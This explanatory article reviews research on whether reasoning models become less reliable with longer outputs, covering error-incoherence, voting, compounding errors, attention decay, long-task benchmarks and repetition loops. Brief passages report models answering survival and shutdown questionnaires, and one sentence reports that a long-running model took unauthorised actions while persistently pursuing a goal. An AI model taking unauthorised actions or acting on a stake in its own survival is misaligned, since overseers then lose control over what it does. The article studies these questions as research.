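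On SWE-bench, the models worked as agents to fix real bugs in software projects. Each project has automatic tests that the repaired code should pass. Hägele and colleagues recorded each attempt as a list of passes and failures and compared it with a list in which every test passes. Here they measured length mainly by the number of actions the agent took.

They also used AI safety questionnaires like those Gema and colleagues had used to study statements about survival. The models chose between options in one version and answered in their own words in the other. For the second version, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how spread out the 30 lists were. They could not calculate bias for these answers because the questions had no single right answer.

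Finally, they trained small networks, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The network predicted a step, the software applied it, and the network predicted the next step from the new position. This setup is very different from a chatbot, but every run has the same number of steps, so the network can't take longer on hard cases.

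### Three results that seem to conflict

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average trace length and found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer traces. This held for GPQA, SWE-bench and the multiple-choice safety questions. Answers to the open-ended safety questions also mostly became more spread out. In the synthetic task, error-incoherence rose as the steps went on, although it eventually levelled off in the smaller networks once they could no longer follow the right path.

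On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with trace length, but variance grew faster. The rise therefore reflects answers that scattered more in absolute terms, not just division by a smaller error. But the models were less accurate on the questions with longer traces, so the comparison mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Difficulty here means difficulty for a model, since different models tended to reason longest about the same questions, while human experts' difficulty labels predicted trace length poorly.

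To get around this problem, they compared attempts at the same question. For each GPQA question, they split the attempts into those above and below the median trace length. Error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts, while accuracy was similar in the two groups. On SWE-bench, they split the attempts by number of actions and got a similar result.

Answers can become more erratic without becoming less accurate, as two rows of the table show. A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0.4. If its wrong answers are instead spread evenly over three options, the score rises to 0.6, but its accuracy is still 40%.

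Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how consistently they answer each question. One model might always get the first of two questions right and the second wrong, while another gets each right half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but asking a question again can help only with the second model.

Hägele and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget on GPQA. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is the closest they came to a controlled test of length, because they chose the budget. The effect was much smaller than in the other two comparisons and went in the opposite direction. On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they conclude that natural overthinking raises incoherence more than larger budgets reduce it.

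These results are compatible. An unusually long attempt may be one in which the model struggled, while a larger budget gives every attempt more room for checking. Similarly, patients who stay in hospital longest tend to be the sickest, but keeping every patient for an extra day may still make them slightly healthier. A trace of 8,000 tokens could be a troubled attempt at a low budget or a smooth one at a high budget, and there is no reason to expect errors to be equally scattered in both cases.

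Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help because they allow more backtracking and correction, but they found little support for this in the traces. They counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to its length, as a rough sign that the model was checking itself. The count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU, errors were more erratic on questions with more "Waits". Counting one word is a crude test, and a model that is already confused may write "Wait" more often, so these results don't settle whether backtracking and correction explain the benefit.

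### Why comparing attempts at one question doesn't settle the cause

Comparing attempts at the same question controls for question difficulty, but the model still sets the length of each attempt. As with the logic puzzles of Gema and colleagues, early confusion could make a trace longer and its answer more erratic. If so, cutting the trace short wouldn't help.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different explanation. For many questions, a short, plausible argument can support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can support more. An attempt that ends on an obscure option would then need a long trace. The link between longer reasoning and more erratic errors would therefore come from the questions and would be little evidence about the models.

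If long arguments can justify more options, as this explanation suggests, a model pushed to argue for longer might well give more varied answers. But larger budgets mostly didn't make the models' errors more erratic. The budget results fit better with the idea that trouble makes a trace long, though they come from one benchmark and the effects were small.

The changing prompts may also have contributed. If some of the ten sets of example questions led a model both to write more and to answer differently, more of the longer attempts would come from those prompts. Using the same prompt for every attempt would rule this out.

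### When a reliable model looks incoherent

The last row of the table points to a problem with the measure. A model that is right 90% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0.9. Most people would call such a model reliable, but it scores far higher than one that guesses at random. Whenever a model chooses only between the right option and one wrong option, and is right with probability p, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is exactly p, the model's accuracy.

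In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) made this criticism of the logarithmic version, where the effect is even stronger. They invented a three-option question and some sets of nine answers, then scored the sets with the code released by Hägele and colleagues. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, the maximum. Eight identical wrong answers and one right one scored 0.125. An even split between the three options scored 0.940.

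The extreme scores come from how the logarithmic version averages answers. It takes a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities together, and it replaces each zero probability with about one in a trillion to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If eight of nine answers are right, the averaged distribution gives the right option about two billion times as much weight as the wrong one. That average is almost perfectly right, so the bias vanishes and the measure counts the one wrong answer entirely as variance.

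This affects comparisons between models of different sizes, the other main subject of *The Hot Mess of AI*. A small model gets some questions wrong every time, which adds to its error but not to its variance. If a larger model solves those questions, they add nothing to its error, so its score can be higher even if it changes its answers less often.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data for three model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, using four other measures:

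- the entropy of the answers
- how often two answers to one question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's usual one
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, so the larger models were more consistent. The same was true on GPQA.

Their reanalysis covers only model size, and the criticism applies less to the findings on reasoning length. Longer and shorter attempts at the same question had similar accuracy, so the measure's tendency to penalise accurate models can't explain much of the difference between them. When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by reasoning length, accuracy fell as traces grew. On a single question, lower accuracy would often lower the score instead of raising it.

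For a whole group of questions, however, the score also depends on which questions the errors come from. A model makes few errors on easy questions, and most of those errors could come from a handful of questions that it always gets wrong, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key is correct. A few mistakes in the key would lower the easy group's score and make the rise towards the hard group look steeper. Repeating the length analysis with the simpler measures would show how much such questions affect the result.

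In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM had already objected to the definition because a model with almost no error could count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same output would count as coherent. RobertM's other complaints were about model size and the lessons for AI safety, and he accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a result about task length.

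Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that the score measures only what a model's errors consist of, not how many there are or how consistent the successful attempts are. He described the score's relationship with model size as complex, but its relationship with task length as "extremely robust". The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", while an earlier abstract for the ICLR conference used "incoherence". No reply to Graham and colleagues seems to have appeared yet.

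Sohl-Dickstein's defence is fair but limited. The score measures whether a model fails the same way each time it fails. A user who calls a model erratic means something closer to how likely it is to contradict itself, which the score doesn't measure.

Answers can also vary for reasons other than faulty reasoning. Hägele and colleagues show Sonnet 4 switching between two options in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. The example isn't typical, since they picked it for having among the highest variance in the dataset, but it makes indecision a more plausible explanation for Sonnet 4's near-even split on shutdown in the study by Gema and colleagues.

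Graham and colleagues argue that even a coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and collected 20 answers from each model. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. Those that could reason ran with reasoning off or set to low, so the result doesn't show whether long traces would have made them less consistent.

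### Do related answers agree with each other?

An October 2026 study looked at consistency in newer models and found no general link with reasoning length. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities and checked whether the answers fitted together. One kind of question is about a claim from a news source with a known track record. The model has to estimate, in separate conversations, how likely the claim is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim would be in each case. By the law of total probability, the answers should satisfy

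P(true) = P(careful) × P(true | careful) + P(careless) × P(true | careless)

Suppose a model gives the source a 70% chance of being careful, and the claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. Together, these estimates imply a 78% chance that the claim is true. If the model gives 85% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is about 0.47 here.

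| Model | Average gap in log-odds | Variation between wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models wrote the shortest traces. But DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote by far the longest and ranked third in coherence, while Haiku wrote fairly short ones and ranked last. These models differ in much more than trace length, so the ranking can't show how a longer trace would affect any one of them.

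Comparisons within each model are more useful. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and checked whether the wordings that led to more reasoning also led to larger gaps. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero. Across questions, longer reasoning went with larger gaps for Haiku (correlation 0.25) and smaller gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol (−0.22). The other models showed little or no clear relationship.

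The two studies measured different things, so Potash's results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues. A model could give the same set of incompatible probabilities every time, and its answers would then be incoherent by Potash's measure but have no variance. The variation between wordings is closer to what Hägele and colleagues measured, and it too shows no obvious pattern with trace length across the seven models. Potash's sample was also small, and the correlations are uncertain enough that a weak link with length could have been missed, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

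Potash found that, for all seven models, direct answers were further from the true probabilities on questions with larger gaps. A user who doesn't know the right answer could therefore ask a question both directly and in parts, and treat a large disagreement as a reason to doubt the direct answer.

Asking again can reduce only some of these gaps. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps changed direction from one wording to the next, so averaging several answers would cancel out much of the gap. Gemini's gaps were more persistent, so repeating the question would mostly reproduce them.

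### Taking a vote

One remedy for errors that vary between attempts is to ask the model several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the worked example, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.08, leave the bias² at 0.48 and lower error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.14.

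Ghosal and colleagues used a simpler method, majority voting, which takes the most common answer. A model that is right 90% of the time will be right 97.2% of the time if it takes the majority of three independent attempts. The high error-incoherence of such a model is therefore partly good news, because its errors are easy to remove.

Voting can also lower accuracy. For the two models that are right 40% of the time, the result depends on how their wrong answers are distributed. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the right answer is still the most common one, and a vote among 100 attempts will pick it about 99% of the time. But if all the wrong answers fall on the same option, that option usually wins the vote. Accuracy then drops from 40% to 35% with three attempts, and it keeps falling as the number of attempts grows.

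Erratic errors are easier to correct than consistent ones if someone can compare several answers to the same question. This works for numbers and multiple-choice options, but it is harder for essays, which almost never match word for word. Repeating a task is also often impractical for agents, as Hägele and colleagues point out, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't always try again.

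### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

A plain vote gives every trace the same weight, even if some are much less trustworthy than others. To identify the less trustworthy ones, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. If it did, that answer got a full vote. If it didn't, the original and new answers each got a smaller vote.

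The method works because right answers recur more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of science problems, and found this pattern in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its right answers but only 22% of its wrong ones. The difference ranged from 7 percentage points for one model to 60 for another. These rates cover only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

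Iwase and colleagues also prove when their weighted vote beats an ordinary one, in the simple case of one right and one wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a trace gives the right answer, and let r and w be the chances that a right or a wrong answer comes back. If the regenerated answer is different, both answers get the same partial vote, so these votes cancel out. Only the repeated answers matter, and with enough traces the right answer wins if

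p × r > (1 − p) × w, or equivalently p > w ÷ (r + w)

With an ordinary vote, p has to be above 50%. With the average rates for GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, 0.66 and 0.22, the threshold falls to about 25%. The right answer could then win the vote even if most of the model's traces were wrong. The 25% figure is only an illustration, because real problems have more than two possible answers and the rates differ between problems.

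Regenerating the last quarter of a trace takes fewer tokens than writing a whole new one. In the median case, the weighted vote matched ordinary voting's best accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

A repeated answer can still be wrong. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 62% of its wrong answers, perhaps because the mistake was already in the part of the trace that Iwase and colleagues kept. The method also requires access to the trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. If a product hides its reasoning, a user can only ask the whole question again in a new conversation, and a mistake that the model makes every time will look as stable as a right answer.

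## Does reliability fall as the generated text grows?

A task with a hundred steps gives a model a hundred chances to go wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is

success = pⁿ

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, success is 92% for 8 steps, 72% for 32 and 37% for 100, even though the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Falling success on longer tasks is therefore no evidence that long output degrades a model. To show degradation, an experiment has to find that the error rate per step rises as the output grows.

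Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the longest task a model can finish with success rate s:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, the task length n is about 69 steps when the per-step success rate p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Raising p by less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a short test, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

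The formula assumes that the risk of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever came before, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues note that Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But reasoning models often go back and fix mistakes, as in Raschka's example of a trace in which the model tries 5 and 5 before finding 3 and 7.

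Repair changes the prediction a lot. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability e at each step and, once its work contains a mistake, has a chance c of repairing it at each later step. The chance that the work is right after n steps is then

c ÷ (c + e) + e ÷ (c + e) × (1 − c − e)ⁿ

With c = 0, this is the original formula. With e = 1% and c = 20%, the chance levels off at about 95% as the task gets longer. The table compares this case with two models that never repair errors. One has a constant 1% error rate, and the other's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points per step.

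| Steps | Constant errors, no repair | Constant errors, with repair | Rising errors, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| 32 | 72% | 95% | 66% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 13% |

After 8 steps the three models look almost the same, so a short test can't tell them apart.

Errors may also cluster in certain runs. If half of all runs are free of errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% rate.

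What counts as a step also matters. A trace of 10,000 tokens contains fewer than 10,000 chances to fail, because in most places another word would have done just as well. Nobody knows how many such chances a free-form trace contains, so researchers mostly use artificial tasks in which they can check every step.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The first models they tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families of 2025 and answered without a reasoning trace.

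All but the two smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of flawless runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate could explain that drop, but Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. This score fell too, so the models were getting worse at the individual step.

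Either the length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length caused part of the decline. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

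Larger models lost less accuracy as the number of turns grew, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but less accurate when it did.

Reasoning did solve the problem in this test. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a flawless one. Their traces didn't refer to earlier answers, so the models seem to have worked out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its context. For models without reasoning, deleting earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors, while asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully remove it.

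However, the mistakes in this experiment were in the answers to earlier turns, and the traces from those turns were no longer in the text. Within a single long trace, a mistake at token 2,000 is still in the text at token 20,000. The experiment doesn't show whether a mistake earlier in the same trace makes new ones more likely.

A second test by Sinha and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They gave the model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have replaced all of these, but even in 2025 a model could carry out thousands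 of simple operations in one go without its errors compounding. Addition is an easy case, though, because a model can split the list into groups and add them in any order.

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran the small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, through 400 steps of bookkeeping. At each step the model received a record, numbered it, added two integers and had to report whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the numbering was never wrong. In a follow-up with 20 runs of 200 steps, Serval replaced the model's count about halfway through with one that was 10 too high. The model kept counting from the wrong number in every run and never corrected it. When the true count appeared before every message, the model returned to it within two steps.

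After the planted error, the model still added one correctly each time. Every later number would therefore be wrong when compared with the correct sequence, even though there was only one error.

The model got worse at the duplicate check as the text grew. The chance of a first mistake at any given step rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. False alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. It also missed many repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and gaps that long could only occur late in a run. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, it missed no more repeats late in the run than early on. Over the same 400 steps, one of the other two skills showed no clear change and the other was perfect.

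### Weaker attention to earlier text

The user's question comes at the beginning, and a long trace moves the model further and further away from it. For each new token, a transformer gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

These weights, called attention, determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. If all the scores were equal, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but 1% in a text of 20,000. A trained model can keep much of the weight on important words by giving them high scores, but scores may also fall with distance.

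Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores fall in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B wrote traces for 60 AIME problems, and a much larger model marked five to seven important conclusions in each trace. The researchers then inserted line breaks and spaces as filler between a conclusion and the final answer. Increasing the distance by 40% lowered the conclusion's average score in the last relevant layer by 19.2% in Qwen and 3.3% in Gemma.

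It is hard to say how much either figure matters. The weights depend on differences between scores, so an equal drop in every score wouldn't change the weights. The large gap between the two models also suggests that the effect is minor in some designs.

Lei and colleagues next tested whether bringing the conclusions closer improves the answers. They had six models stop up to three times, write down their main conclusions so far and then continue. With three stops, accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.65 points on average and 9.2 at most. Most of the gains are small, which makes it doubtful that fading attention is the main reason long traces go wrong. Writing a summary might also help by making the model sort out what it has established. Lei and colleagues' mathematical proof that their method raises peak accuracy assumes that access to earlier conclusions falls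 towards zero with distance.

Another of their experiments shows how much the content of a long text matters. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to the right answer on AIME problems with different material in place of its reasoning:

| Material before the answer | Average length in tokens | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 16,731 | 51% |
| A summary of its conclusions | 236 | 39% |
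| The trace, then the summary | 16,967 | 55% |
| Random tokens, then the summary | 16,967 | 13% |

The last two texts were equally long and ended with the same conclusions, yet the right answer was more than four times as probable after one as after the other. Distance can't explain this, because the conclusions were right next to the answer both times. Random tokens are an extreme example, but a trace full of abandoned attempts may do some of the same harm.

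If attention to the prompt weakens, the model should also become worse at following the user's instructions. Two papers disagree about this. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that models followed instructions less well when their reasoning was longer, and suggests that the distance between request and answer may be one reason. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that reasoning often reduced attention to the parts of the prompt that stated the user's constraints, and reduced it most when reasoning made the model break them. But it found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well the model followed instructions. The results may differ because the first paper includes experiments that pushed models to continue, which have the same drawback as the forced continuation of Ghosal and colleagues.

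Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combined attention with two other signals in a "Fatigue Index":

index = 0.40 × lost attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and drift measures how far its internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt. Marwah and colleagues say that "fatigue" is only an analogy. They tested nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but ran most of the experiments on one old model, OPT-2.7B.

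Given one output from the most repetitive quarter and one from the rest, the index ranked the repetitive one higher about 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lost attention alone did so only 31% of the time, so in this test the outputs with less attention to the prompt were, if anything, less repetitive. Entropy alone reached 95%, as expected, since a model that is repeating itself is usually almost certain of the next token.

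The outputs were also no longer than 120 tokens, and the index rose most sharply over the first five tokens. A rise that early is unlikely to be caused by long generation, and we can infer little from these results about a reasoning trace a hundred times as long.

### Text longer than anything in training

During reinforcement learning, developers limit the length of the traces because long ones take a lot of compute. The model earns a reward only if it finishes within the limit, so it gets no practice at reasoning beyond it. According to *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), when a problem needs more reasoning than the limit allowed, the model may stop too soon or continue into text that is unlike anything in its training and often repetitive and verbose. The paper also reports that with earlier attempts to train models for greater lengths, accuracy kept improving up to three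 or four times the training limit and then levelled off.

Wu and colleagues' method avoids very long traces. The model reasons for a limited stretch, writes a short summary, discards the trace and starts again from the question and the summary. Each stretch stays within the length familiar to the model, even if the total far exceeds it. They used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens. On problems from the November 2025 edition of HMMT, another mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. On a set of olympiad problems, it rose from 41% with 16,000 tokens to 58% with 256,000.

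Half a million tokens of reasoning can therefore improve an answer, at least when the model never has to read more than a small part of them at once. This is good evidence against the idea that the total amount of reasoning causes the fall in reliability. It doesn't show that unfamiliar length is the cause, however. Starting afresh also removes old mistakes from the text and brings the important conclusions closer, so self-conditioning and fading attention would both predict the same improvement.

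### Tests of long tasks

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) of NVIDIA tested whether newer open models become less reliable as their outputs grow longer. They had the models transform every entry in long lists or tables, for example by working out a sum, sorting identifiers, looking up words or rearranging columns. Input and output together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with roughly half of the tokens in the output. They scored the models by the share of entries that were exactly right. If the error rate were constant and the entries were independent, this share would be the same at every length.

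| Model | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.909 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.883 | 0.441 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.711 | 0.138 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 0.719 | 0.036 |

Across the seven models that completed the full test, the score fell by an average of 62.8% from its starting value. DeepSeek's fell by 39%.

Accuracy differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. At the greatest length, DeepSeek still got 96% of the entries right on the sums, but only 26% on the tables. It could evidently write some 60,000 tokens coherently. The tables also became harder as they grew, since the model had to find each cell among many more. In one version, it had to look up words in a dictionary that grew from at most 19 adjectives and 19 nouns to as many as 125 of each.

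Many of the other failures came from models losing their place. When the lines to be sorted had no numbers, accuracy at the greatest length was 64% lower. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, because one skipped line puts every later line in the wrong position. But the models also often wrote correctly sorted lists of the wrong identifiers, so they could still sort but had lost track of which line they were on. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the items and splitting long jobs into small parts.

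Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting in these tests, and none of the models produced reasoning tokens. The input also grew with the output. The results therefore cover long answers to long prompts, and may not apply to a long reasoning trace that follows a short question.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The models kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string of characters or followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. For 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, pⁿ, the chance of completing n steps when each succeeds with probability p, fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. This suggests that much of the decline on long tasks comes from a roughly constant error rate per step.

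In the chain task, seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% with four links, 67% with eight and 27% with 16. A constant error rate that gives 27% at 16 links would give only 72% at four, so this model seems to have become less reliable as it went on. However, each score probably rests on only about 15 runs, since all the scores look like fractions of 15.

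Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error rises as a run continues. But the models rarely recovered from a mistake. If a wrong balance stays wrong, accuracy will fall during a run even if new mistakes are no more common at the end than at the start. Sinha and colleagues' scoring method avoids this problem, so their evidence for a rising error rate is stronger.

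Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. When Mittal shortened the context but kept the number of steps the same, success declined faster. But shortening the context also removes information that the model may need, so the test can't rule out that a longer context also lowers success.

The paper's forecasts also need caution. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and forecasts a success rate of 42% for tasks with 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging over very different cases might explain the gap. If half the combinations had a reliability of 0.99 and half had 0.23, none would be near the mean of 0.61, and average success would be 46% at 8 steps and 18% at 100.

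Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. They gave 16 open models a starting fact and a chain of up to 128 rules of the form "if A, then B", then asked whether the last statement was true. At 128 rules, 14 of the models were right at least 95% of the time. Under the simple formula, that would require a reliability of about 0.9996 per step.

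But the correct answer in these chains was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score. In another part of the study, one rule contradicted the chain and the correct answer was "Indeterminate". The seven models without reasoning, which had all scored 100% on the long chains, usually answered "True" here too and got almost no questions right. They were also limited to 128 output tokens, so their results don't measure the effect of long output, only of long input.

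The nine reasoning models are more informative. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, got 73% of the contradictory cases right, so it wasn't just answering "True". Of the longest chains, it finished 18 within its limit and solved them all. But the only two models that scored below 95% on those chains, at 85% and 70%, were also reasoning models. The study shows that some models can follow a long, tidy chain, but 20 or fewer trials per model are too few to establish how often they fail.

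### Runs that last for hours

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and concludes that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer. That could happen even with a constant error rate, because the probability of getting n steps right in a row, pⁿ, is itself non-linear. The review cites a more informative 2025 study, in which web agents succeeded at 40–50% of tasks in a short setting but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The agents failed mostly by losing track of the objective and getting stuck in loops. In another study, programming agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had failed.

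Models have nevertheless become much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. In METR's 2025 study, as Albayaydh and colleagues summarise it, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over four hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its May 2026 update, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

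A model whose work always failed after a few hundred steps could hardly reach such a time horizon, but the figure doesn't measure how often output degrades. The 16 hours are a person's working time, and the model may need far less or far more. METR scores the finished work, so a run with a hundred mistakes that the model later repaired counts the same as a flawless one. A failed run also counts the same whether the model wrote gibberish or chose a sensible approach that didn't work. Tasks that take people longer are often harder in other ways too, so the effects of length and difficulty are again hard to separate.

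The harness can divide a run of several hours into many separate requests and summarise or drop older material along the way, much as Wu and colleagues did with their small model. A successful run of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model could have reasoned for the same number of tokens without a break.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a long-running model had taken unauthorised actions. The model persistently pursued a goal, which is a serious safety problem but a different one from incoherent output.

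## Why do reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves?

A model that has started to repeat itself often continues until it runs out of tokens. If the trace is hidden, the user sees a long wait followed by an empty response, an error or a fragment of text.

Sound reasoning also reuses phrases and formulas, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. This rule is deliberately strict. When they lowered both numbers to 10, the loop rate of one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as one that kept using the same algebraic expression.

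Other papers define a loop differently. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) counts any run with four identical lines in a row. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) requires that a run both repeat itself and hit its token limit, and it puts runs that keep reconsidering without repeating their wording in a separate category. Loop rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

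### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues recount that early language models often repeated themselves, especially at low temperatures, and that repetition became less common as models grew and their training data improved. Severe looping returned with reasoning models, probably because the traces they learn from contain a lot of restating, checking and backtracking.

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 AIME problems and collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. Several of the models were "students" trained to imitate the traces of a larger "teacher". All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

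| Model | Responses that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

If OpenThinker3 had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a key cause of looping is errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training traces and those the student model learns.

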